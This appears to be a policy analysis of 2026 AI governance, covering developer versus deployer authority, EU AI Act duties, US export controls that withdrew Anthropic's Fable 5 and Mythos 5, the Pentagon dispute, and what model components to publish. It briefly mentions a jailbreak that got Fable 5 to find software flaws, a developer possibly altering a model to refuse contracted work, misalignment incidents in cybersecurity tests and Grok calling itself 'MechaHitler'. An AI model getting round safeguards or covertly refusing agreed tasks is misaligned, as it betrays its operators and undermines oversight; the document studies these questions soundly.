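| Criterion | What it asks | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence alignment | Does whoever decides also bear the consequences? | Weak to moderate | Strong |
| Context sensitivity | Can they tell apart actions that look alike but differ in importance? | Moderate | Strong |
| Runtime portability | Do the controls still work when the organisation uses several suppliers? | Weak | Strong |
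| Evidentiary closure | Is there a record of what happened, who approved it and under which policy? | Moderate | Strong |
| Frontier-risk visibility | Can they see new dangers in the model early? | Strong | Moderate |
| Anti-concentration | Does the arrangement avoid giving a few companies more power? | Weak | Strong |

Deployers score better on five of the six criteria, but the scores are Wang's own judgements and the criteria favour that result. Wang writes from Ond Holdings, a company in Toronto, and recommends a method called Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, which attaches approvals and evidence to each action an AI agent takes. The criteria include portability and record-keeping, which the method is meant to provide. Wang admits that this connection creates a risk of bias. Counting criteria is also misleading, since seeing a catastrophic danger early could matter more than the other five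 criteria together.

The argument holds despite these weaknesses because it is narrower than the score suggests. Wang accepts that developers may need an emergency veto over catastrophic uses, and that organisations differ widely in how well they govern themselves. Developers can therefore set a minimum standard for everybody, but they can't decide whether one bank's transfer or one hospital's disclosure complies with that organisation's own duties. Some customers would leave such decisions to the supplier because it is cheaper. Wang replies that they can buy the tools but will still have to explain to regulators or their own customers what went wrong.

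Wang cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology chiefs said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control.

### How the EU divides the duties

The EU's AI Act gives duties to both developers and their customers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in the course of its work. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, Article 14 requires that they be designed so people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 makes deployers responsible for using them properly, assigning people to oversee them, monitoring them and keeping their logs. Deployers can decide how to organise their own staff and resources to carry out the provider's oversight measures.

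Wang reads this as a mixed arrangement that leans towards the provider, because the provider's design determines which steps a deployer, such as a hospital, can see and therefore supervise.

Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had separate duties to document their models and inform the companies that build on them. The high-risk rules have been postponed to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Under Article 25, an organisation that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes a provider itself, with a provider's duties.

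### An agent in a hospital's records system

Suppose a hospital technician asks an AI agent to merge 3,000 pairs of duplicate patient records in the live system that doctors use. If the agent wrongly merges the records of two different people, a doctor treating one may see the other's allergies. Restoring the database from a backup wouldn't undo the effects of a drug already given because of the error.

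Wang's example of a change to a live business system suggests how to divide the decisions:

| Decision | Who should make it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model is safe enough to sell with tools that can alter live systems | Developer | It has the test results |
| Whether the agent pauses by default before an irreversible command | Developer | It can build the pause in for every customer |
| Whether any agent may touch patient records, and with what permissions | Hospital | It knows what depends on the records |
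| When the change happens, who approves it and how to undo it | Hospital | It knows its staff, its quiet hours and its backups |
| What exactly to ask for, and whether the agent's plan matches | Technician | Nobody else knows what the request meant |
| Whether to stop if something looks wrong | Any of the three | Waiting usually costs less than a bad merge |

The technician should not be able to widen the agent's permissions, even when in a hurry. The developer, which sees the job only as a series of database commands, has no good reason to decide whether the merge happens on Tuesday or Sunday.

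This division is sound in principle but fails in practice in at least four places. One is the hospital's approval, which may mean little. If the agent gets 99.5% of the 3,000 pairs right, it will mix up 15 pairs of patients. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each pair would need 100 hours to check them all, and one who checked a random 100 would have only about a 40% chance of finding even one mistake. The hospital has the authority to approve the work but doesn't know, as the developer does, how often the model makes mistakes and on what kinds of records. Developers would have to share that information for the approval to mean much.

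The developer's safeguards can also interfere partway through a job. A command that alters thousands of medical records can look like an attack, and a fallback like Fable 5's would then switch the rest of the job to a model that the hospital never tested or approved. The hospital can protect itself by making the change as a single transaction, which the database applies in full or not at all, and by having the agent stop whenever the model changes.

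There is often a third company between the developer and the customer. For example, a supplier of hospital software may have built the agent on the developer's model, chosen its tools and written its standing instructions. Under the EU's definitions, the supplier would then be the provider of the system and the developer the provider of the model. After an accident, each could plausibly blame the other.

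Wang's first criterion fails worst. Wang gives the deployer the final say largely because it bears the consequences, and a hospital does face lawsuits and regulators. But the patient takes the wrong drug and has no part in any of these decisions. The same is true whenever an agent damages someone else's system. Bearing some of the consequences makes an organisation more careful but doesn't entitle it to impose the rest on others, which is why hospitals answer to regulators for much else that they do.

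When a decision involves both a dangerous capability and a local consequence, Wang recommends requiring both the developer and the deployer to agree. That is sensible for a records merge, which can wait a week. It would be harder to defend during a ransomware attack, when a hospital may need an agent to change access rights immediately and a refusal by either side would leave the wards without records. The developer and deployer would have to settle beforehand who can override a block in an emergency, and for how long.

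### Limits that developers agree among themselves

Dividing authority between a developer and its customers does not address competition from other developers. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, several heads of leading laboratories said publicly in September 2026 that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow it alone. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for laboratories to act collectively and for governments to monitor that action and change the incentives.

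On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more specific proposal. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), developers would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may surpass human ability. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The limits would restrict capability, so they would apply earlier than a rule about releases.

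They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is a number for how badly a model predicts text. For each word in a test passage, the model gives a probability p to the word that actually comes next. Perplexity is

e^(−average of ln p)

A model that gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity is better. The measure is appealing for use in an agreement because it is a single number that any laboratory can compute, and developers would not first have to agree on which abilities are dangerous.

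Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. This training by trial and reward can make a model much better at tasks such as programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company close to the limit could keep improving its products by putting more effort into reinforcement learning.

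Kaplan's objections are strong. Another is that a better harness, such as the one Lin and colleagues developed, raises a model's scores but does not change its weights, so its perplexity stays the same. A better agreement would probably combine several measures, including what a complete system can do in realistic tests, though this would lead to more argument over every figure.

Developers would also need someone to verify the numbers, since each would have reason to understate its own progress. Competition law may be an obstacle too, because regulators and courts are generally suspicious of rivals who agree to hold back their products. An agreement would bind only its signatories, so if Moonshot AI stayed out, it could go on publishing the weights of models that the others had promised not to build.

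## Decisions by governments

A developer must obey the law of the country where it works, even if it stays out of agreements with its rivals. In 2026 the US government began to influence who could use the strongest AI models. It first offered to test models that companies volunteered, and ten days later it sent Anthropic an order that took two models off the market. At the same time, it was fighting Anthropic in court over whether a developer may limit the government's own use of a model.

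### The executive order of 2 June

Anthropic's announcement in April that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws worried officials in Washington. President Donald Trump was due to sign an order on advanced AI in May but cancelled the signing because he disliked the text. He said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to PBS.

He signed a revised order on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process with three parts:

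1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides with the help of classified tests whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government work together to select the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

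The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public might wait much longer for it. This part of the order cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence to develop or release AI models, and the order gives nobody rights they could enforce against the government in court.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, pointed out that the order did not define a covered frontier model and that developers could decline to take part. The agencies had until 1 August to work out the details. The government made its first major decision about a model long before that deadline, using a different power.

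### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to vetted customers. On 12 June, it received a letter placing both models under export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

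The US government's letter barred every foreign national from using the models, including US residents and Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

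The concern turned out to be the technique Amazon's researchers had used to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. No company can yet prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only under a law with a clear, fair and transparent process.

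Many security specialists also thought the order was a mistake. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter that nearly 150 security leaders signed. SC Media reported that they described models of this class as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that they considered what the jailbreak allowed to be ordinary code review. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent against defensive research with American models (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). He works for an AI security company, so he had a professional interest in keeping such models available, but Anthropic's later comparison with weaker models supported the signatories' technical claim.

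Members of Congress questioned the directive's legal basis in a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the public notice process for controlling an emerging technology, what evidence there was of a risk of "military intelligence end use" (the wording of one export rule), and whether models that remained unrestricted had the same abilities. Outsiders had trouble assessing any of this because, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted, the government had not published the directive.

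On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. The public had lost Fable 5 for 19 days, five days longer than some vetted customers had lost Mythos 5, even though Fable 5 had stronger safeguards. That order makes sense if the government was mainly worried about who the users were, since it knew much more about a few American infrastructure companies than about the public.

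Besides training the new classifier, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, and provide computing power for the testers' research. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). He may have meant only that the model was now secure enough, but the phrase could cover almost anything a government wants from a company.

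Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the old and the new safeguards and thought them extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts thought better of the original safeguards than its order implied. The government may have had other evidence it kept secret, but it has given the public no reason to think so.

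### GPT-5.6 Sol and its approved customers

On the day the government partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had planned to offer it widely at once, but *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explained that, at the government's request, the release would begin with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses, defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the limit as "the strongest path to broader availability" within weeks.

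OpenAI did not name the initial customers, who numbered about 20. Accounts of the government's role differed slightly. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government which partners were participating, while AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the customers as approved by the administration. If OpenAI needed approval, rather than only informing the government, then the choice of customers was not its own.

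Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were deciding company by company who got the newest model: "No law. No process. No oversight." On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

In mid-July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme for companies and the government to find and fix software flaws together. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said that officials were deciding which organisations could use new frontier models. One of them said that future early-access programmes would need explicit approval for each partner. That would take away Anthropic's power to choose its own partners, as it had done in Project Glasswing.

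A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases, that testing and meetings are voluntary, and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

CNBC's sources were anonymous, so their description of the new programme is hard to verify, though OpenAI had openly acknowledged that it narrowed a launch because the government asked. The denial may accurately describe the formal rules, under which OpenAI could have refused. But the company had just seen the government shut down a competitor's best models, and its explanation suggests that it expected refusal to delay the full launch.

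### De facto licensing

The agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, but the administration did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, noted that it was still unknown which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether developers in the programme may share their models with foreign governments. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the administration was still withholding information about it.

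In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result de facto licensing, meaning that developers need the government's permission in practice although no law requires it. No single step amounted to a licence, but the government now sets the standards for a model, influences who gets it early and affects when the public can have it. The export controls on Anthropic also showed every other developer what could happen if the government objected. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion by 26 June, so the criticism doesn't come only from the president's opponents.

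The term fits the events of June and early July well. Whether it fits the rest of the year depends on what happens when a developer ignores a request, and no company is publicly known to have ignored one. Under an ordinary licensing system, applicants would also know what they have to show, when to expect a decision and how to appeal. American developers have to take the government's wishes into account without knowing any of this.

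A legal challenge would be difficult. If the June directive rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main export control statute, most of the usual rules on how courts review agencies would not apply to it. A company could still claim that an order violated the Constitution, but it would be suing officials whose cooperation it needs for its next release.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

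By June the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) had been in conflict with Anthropic for months. They had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for national security work but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the events as the court described them. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, meaning that a supplier's product could compromise the systems that depend on it. Three days later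 the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two legal powers:

| Court | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Federal court in San Francisco, August 2026 | For Anthropic | The department had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI use |
| Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 | For the department, by two votes to one | The department had enough grounds to see Claude as a national security risk under a 2018 law on secure purchasing |

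The decisions do not directly contradict each other, since each court considered a different designation (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The second decision mattered more in practice because one valid designation was enough for the department to keep removing Claude and to bar contractors from using it in defence work. Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and was considering further review (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

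Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the contract allowed. Hosting is useful as a safety measure because the developer can still change the model, but this also means an army can't be certain that the model will work tomorrow as it did today.

The hidden limit in Fable 5 makes the fear seem more plausible, though it came three months after Hegseth's decision. A buyer could also address the risk more narrowly by requiring a fixed version of the model that runs on the buyer's own computers and that the supplier cannot alter.

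### Refusing a lawful use

The first argument for the Defense Department's position is democratic. Voters choose the president and Congress, who decide what the armed forces may do, and nobody elected Anthropic. A supplier that adds its own prohibitions is making military policy. If only two or three companies can build a certain kind of system and they all ban the same use, they can prevent it even when the public's representatives have authorised it.

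Anthropic's best reply is that the law has not caught up with the technology. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, the company's chief executive, observes that American agencies can legally buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it in bulk. AI makes such analysis far more revealing, so a government could learn intimate details about every citizen without breaking any rule. Amodei also points out that a fully automated drone army could carry out an unlawful order that human soldiers might refuse.

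These arguments support the ban on mass surveillance better than the ban on autonomous warfare. Amodei accepts that a democracy may need fully autonomous weapons against a foreign enemy, and would prohibit only their use at home. Anthropic could still reasonably withhold a model that is not reliable enough to control weapons. That would be a technical judgement about its own product, which it would have to reconsider as the product improved.

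A company should normally be free to refuse a use before it signs a contract, as long as it does so openly. The government can then buy from another company. OpenAI signed an agreement for classified work one day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress, so the government still had a supplier. Once a company has agreed to a use, it has much less right to interfere, and secretly weakening the model would be indefensible.

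The government may stop buying from a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but the San Francisco court found it illegal to punish the supplier for stating those terms in public. If every capable developer refused a use that the government considered essential, Congress could settle the matter openly by passing a law that bans or authorises the use.

### Arguments for state authority

The most obvious reason to involve governments is that developers have no public mandate. But officials normally get their mandate from laws, and Congress had not passed one for any of the decisions in June. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully require preclearance without a statute. The need for a mandate is therefore a better argument for legislation than for private requests to companies.

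Governments also have information that developers lack. The NSA may know which systems an adversary is preparing to attack, and it can test a model together with secret knowledge of software flaws, revealing added capabilities that a developer's own tests would miss. IAPS, an AI policy research institute, welcomed the order's classified benchmarks and closer coordination with industry as steps towards a more systematic approach.

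People outside government cannot check a decision based on secret information. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers at least know whether the government will review their model. Judges with security clearance could examine what stays classified.

A government can also require every company in its territory to delay a release, whereas a developer that delays alone out of caution may lose customers to its rivals. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, therefore thinks that the June order created the outline of a workable system and should have made it mandatory. The argument is weaker for rivals abroad. China's Moonshot AI announced its open-weight Kimi K3 in the same week that CNBC reported on Washington's control of access. David Sacks, a former White House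 adviser on AI, commented that "this is how you lose the AI race."

Even a delay that covers only American models can help if defenders use the time. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the June order as an attempt to give defenders a head start over adversaries, but warns that finding flaws is often easier than fixing them. Anthropic's models, for example, found flaws in open-source software faster than maintainers could patch them. Without money for patching, a review period would protect few of the many users it delays.

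### Arguments against it

Political favouritism is the most serious objection. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but excludes the Democratic National Committee. A president could also delay a company's model while approving a rival's. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, and compares this with China, where the state can veto AI products and their output.

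Some observers thought the government had already shown favouritism. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the suspicion that the administration acted less out of fear of Fable 5 than to hurt a company it had been feuding with. The timing makes this plausible, but the government also restricted GPT-5.6 Sol two weeks later, without any comparable feud with OpenAI. It did treat the two companies differently, making Fable 5's developer withdraw a product already on sale but only requiring OpenAI to launch more slowly. Without the government's reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the difference reflected hostility, the jailbreak report or the fact that Fable 5 was already out.

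The usual protection against favouritism is to separate the technical finding from the political decision. The June order did little to separate them. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* noted that the order gave the White House chief of staff a specific role in the provision on covered models. The order also put the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse for software flaws and gave several agencies with more technical expertise only a consulting role.

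Lack of expertise is another problem. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had done no preparatory work and hired none of the necessary experts. In remarks that PYMNTS reproduced, he called the outcome an "almost vibes-based system". CAISI's testers are an exception, and a government could employ many more people like them. But experts only help if officials consult them before deciding, and there is no public evidence that anyone asked CAISI whether the Amazon technique was dangerous before the Commerce Department sent its letter.

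Government reviews can create security risks. The Congressional Research Service warns that storing sensitive details of models and cyber threats in federal systems would make those systems a target. Giving several agencies early access also creates more places from which a restricted model could leak, as Mythos Preview did through a contractor.

Foreign users had the least protection. The June directive barred them because of their nationality, regardless of how they used the model. When Mythos 5 returned on 26 June, only American organisations regained access at first, although Project Glasswing by then had members in more than 15 countries. A government owes more to its own citizens than to others, and export controls have always rested on that principle. But hospitals in Canada and Ohio may run the same software, and an attacker who breaks into one learns how to break into the other.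 The risk consultancy RANE (2026) thought American restrictions could also help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

Rules that cover published weights could also conflict with free-speech law in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. A ban on publishing a file is closer to censorship than a safety rule for a hosted service is, and American courts are very reluctant to let officials stop a publication in advance.

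The case for letting a government block a model is stronger than the case for letting it choose the model's customers. If a danger is serious enough to justify a block, experts can test for it and judges can review it. Choosing customers requires many small judgements about which companies deserve an advantage, and it is much harder to show that any one judgement was unfair. A government could instead publish the criteria for early access and let developers apply them, with officials adding critical organisations that a developer has overlooked.

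### Who could block a release

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ mainly in what a developer would have to do before releasing a model.

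Amodei would let the government block or reverse a model's release only because of four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Qualified outsiders, either a public agency or private organisations that the government inspects, would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power for these risks. Amodei compares this with the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

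The European Union's AI Act does not require approval before a company releases a general-purpose model. The developer of a model that reaches a set threshold of training computation must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Commission can evaluate the model and, under Article 93, request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall it. A company that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to impose such fines since August 2026.

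| Arrangement | Power over a release | How a developer could challenge a block |
|---|---|---|
| US practice in 2026 | The Commerce Department can use export controls; other officials make requests | Mostly by negotiation, or a constitutional claim |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | Federal courts, unless the final law provides otherwise |
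| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Federal courts, unless the final law provides otherwise |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The government could block models, place evaluators inside companies and limit how fast capabilities grow | Federal courts, unless the final law provides otherwise |
| Amodei's proposal | The government could block a model after outside testing, for four risks only | Amodei wants protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions but names no appeal |
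| EU AI Act | The European Commission can request withdrawal and impose fines | The company has a right to be heard first and can go to the EU's courts |

In the United States, courts would by default review an agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets them set it aside if it is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's powers. That would be a large improvement on the events of June, because the agency would have to produce a record of its reasons.

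It also matters whether a developer needs approval before release or the government has to act to stop it. Under the MONITOR Act, a model would stay off the market until the regulator approved it, so a slow or understaffed regulator would delay the developer's release. Where the government has to act to stop a release, as in the EU, a slow regulator lets dangerous models through. Prior approval, like limits on use, is easier to justify when the possible harm is more severe.

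Ordinary appeals would probably be too slow under any of these arrangements. The Washington court ruled almost seven months after Hegseth's decision, while Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 at hacking about five months after Mythos 5 was released. A company that won its case after seven months would get back a model that competitors had already matched. Conner recommends that Congress give the executive only a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. A block that expired after two or three weeks unless a judge extended it would let officials respond to an emergency and force them to show their evidence while the decision still mattered.

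A country's power also depends on where the developer works. The Commission can remove a model from the European market, but the company could still sell it elsewhere. The Commerce Department's letter made Fable 5 unavailable to Europeans as well, and no European authority took part in that decision.

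## What should still be published

A developer that restricts a system still has to decide which parts of it to publish. Anthropic, for example, can keep the weights of Mythos 5 on its own servers and still publish how the model performed in tests, what its filters miss and what has gone wrong in use.

### Deciding component by component

Solaiman sorts what a developer could release into three overlapping classes:

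- The model itself, meaning the weights and any way to query, adapt or examine it.
- Components for analysing risk, such as test results, records of how the developer collected its data, and information about the people who helped to adapt the model. Developers may withhold these to protect intellectual property or privacy, or because people have not consented.
- Components for rebuilding the model, such as the training code, its settings and a technical paper on the method. Here the usual reasons for secrecy are competition, intellectual property and misuse.

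Training data is useful for both analysing risk and rebuilding the model. Classifying components by these uses still helps, because a reason for withholding one component often doesn't apply to another. For example, concern that someone will rebuild a model can justify withholding its training code, but not its test results, which aren't enough to rebuild it.

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, divide AI systems more finely, into eight components ranging from computing hardware to the workforce. They criticise American and European policy for taking "open" to mean little more than downloadable weights. They argue that openness is good only as a means to other goals, such as safety or competition, so policymakers should ask which component a developer would open, how far and for what purpose.

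They give the example of a self-driving car that hits a Black woman in a wheelchair at night. The training data would show whether the model was trained on enough examples of people like her in the dark, and the car's logs would show whether it detected her and when it braked. The example supports access for investigators more than publication, since a court or regulator could obtain the same material confidentially. Publication is more valuable when nobody yet knows there is anything to investigate.

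The table applies this approach to eight components of a system dangerous enough to restrict. The last column is a judgement based on the assumption that the developer has checked whether outsiders could reassemble the system from what it publishes.

| Component | What outsiders gain | What a misuser or competitor gains | What leading developers do | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Study of the model's inner workings; a copy that never changes | A model without safeguards, or without the cost of training | Keep their best models' weights private | Withhold while the weights would add serious danger |
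| Training data | Checks for illegal, private or copied material | Personal data; the results of expensive selection | Withhold almost all of it | Publish a description and let auditors search the data |
| Architecture and training method | Replication; estimates of cost and energy use | Much for a rich rival, little for most misusers | Withhold most details | Publish size and training computation; the rest can be a trade secret |
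| Harness | Repeatable test scores; a view of the agent's permissions | Sometimes a way to strengthen downloadable models | Vary; many coding harnesses are open source | Publish general harnesses; test specialised ones first |
| System instructions | An explanation for refusals and sudden changes in behaviour | Hints for getting round the rules | Anthropic and xAI publish theirs; OpenAI and Google do not | Publish, and mark anything removed |
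| Safety methods | Protections that others can adopt and criticise | A filter to practise against | Describe them, but seldom measure them publicly | Publish methods and error rates; keep the filters private |
| Test results | Evidence of ability and danger | A guide to the most useful model; test questions to train on | Publish results on ability more often than on risk | Publish results and methods; keep dangerous questions private |
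| Incident reports | Failures that testing missed | Details of weaknesses not yet fixed | Publish some accounts; keep usage logs private | Publish soon after a fix, without personal data |

### Weights, data and training methods

Weights are the hardest component to replace with a description, and the case for keeping them secret is also the strongest. Six of the ten models that Nobel and colleagues surveyed had public weights. The other four, Anthropic's Claude 4, Google's Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 4.1, did not.

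Developers are more secretive about training data than about weights. Nine of the ten models had entirely private data, and the tenth, Nvidia's Nemotron-4, had partly open data. Even developers that release a model openly usually don't disclose what it was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases, and none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

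Outsiders can find things in open data that the developer missed or ignored. Nobel and colleagues recount how researchers found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used open dataset for image generators. Publishing the data made this discovery possible, but it also spread the problem to everyone who used the dataset. A developer could avoid spreading such problems by publishing the data's sources, size, languages and filtering rules, and letting an independent auditor search the full collection. It may still hesitate because an honest list of sources can invite copyright lawsuits, but that is a reason to settle copyright law and is unrelated to misuse.

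The training method is mainly a commercial secret, since few people besides rivals could afford to use it. In 2025 only five of the 13 companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* described their model's architecture in detail. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI did not disclose even basic properties such as size. Outsiders can sometimes discover what companies withhold. According to Solaiman, researchers worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by running standard tests through the API.

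IBM disclosed that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for data processing and $2 million for the final pretraining run. Granite is a small model for businesses, so IBM probably gave away less than OpenAI would by publishing the same figures. A company at the frontier can reasonably keep its training methods secret. It has a weaker case for hiding how much computation it used, because that figure helps determine which models carry extra duties under laws such as the EU's AI Act.

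### Harnesses and system instructions

Publishing a harness lets others repeat the developer's tests under the same conditions and shows what an agent may do without asking permission. Nobel and colleagues warn that the code can also help attackers get round filters or abuse the tools connected to a model. That danger is small for ordinary coding harnesses but can be greater for specialised ones such as Big Sleep's.

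System prompts are instructions that set a model's tone and limits, and a new version can quickly change its behaviour. In July 2025 xAI told its chatbot Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided it could substantiate them, and within days Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler". When a company publishes its system prompts, outsiders can look for the cause of such a change without waiting for the company to explain it.

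Someone trying to misuse the system could discover most of what the instructions contain by experiment, so the case for publishing them is strong. Readers still have to trust that the live service uses the published text.

### Safety methods, test results and incidents

Rival developers have good reason to share safety methods, since an accident at one company can damage all of them. But attackers who have a copy of a filter can study it to find ways around it. Signal, a messaging app with mostly public code, keeps its spam filter private because spammers would read the code and adapt. Makers of deepfakes can likewise adjust their images until an open detector no longer flags them. Developers can avoid this by publishing how they built a filter and how often it fails, while keeping the filter itself on their servers.

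Few companies publish how often their models' protections fail. Eight of the 13 companies in the index listed the protections they had trained into their models, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well these worked, and none gave enough detail for others to repeat the measurement. Security is less of an obstacle to publication than companies sometimes suggest. Eight companies described how they guard against theft of their model weights, including Anthropic and Google, which had both cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

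Developers are more willing to publish results that help sales. Twelve of the 13 developers reported testing their models' capabilities, but only four reported risk tests when they released the model. Only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how many of the test questions had also appeared in the training data, so readers can't tell whether a high score partly reflects memorized answers.

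Some test material should stay private. A question about growing a pathogen may contain dangerous information, and future models may train on any question that appears online. The developer can still publish the number of questions, the scoring method, the harness and a few harmless examples, and let an outside laboratory hold the full set.

Incident reports are valuable because even good testing misses problems. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" partly because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Other developers can learn from such incidents only if someone publishes them. A short delay to fix the weakness is reasonable, as it is for software flaws. Usage records were private for all ten models in Nobel and colleagues' survey, which is the right choice for raw logs because they contain people's private conversations.

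### What the transparency scores measure

Researchers at several American universities compile the index by scoring companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in the latest edition, from December 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

Part of the fall in scores comes from a change in the test. The researchers added 55 new questions, made some of the old ones stricter and left only nine unchanged. Seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14 the year before, and companies that submitted reports tended to score higher. But some companies did become more secretive. For instance, AI21 Labs disclosed the computation, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

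A company that publishes its model weights may still disclose little else. Among companies that publish weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30. Companies did best on usage policies, release procedures and protections for customers, and worst on the properties of their training data, where the average was 15%. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list, though the cost might be different for a frontier developer.

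The scores also predate the restricted releases of 2026. Because they count disclosures, a company can earn a point by disclosing a bad practice.

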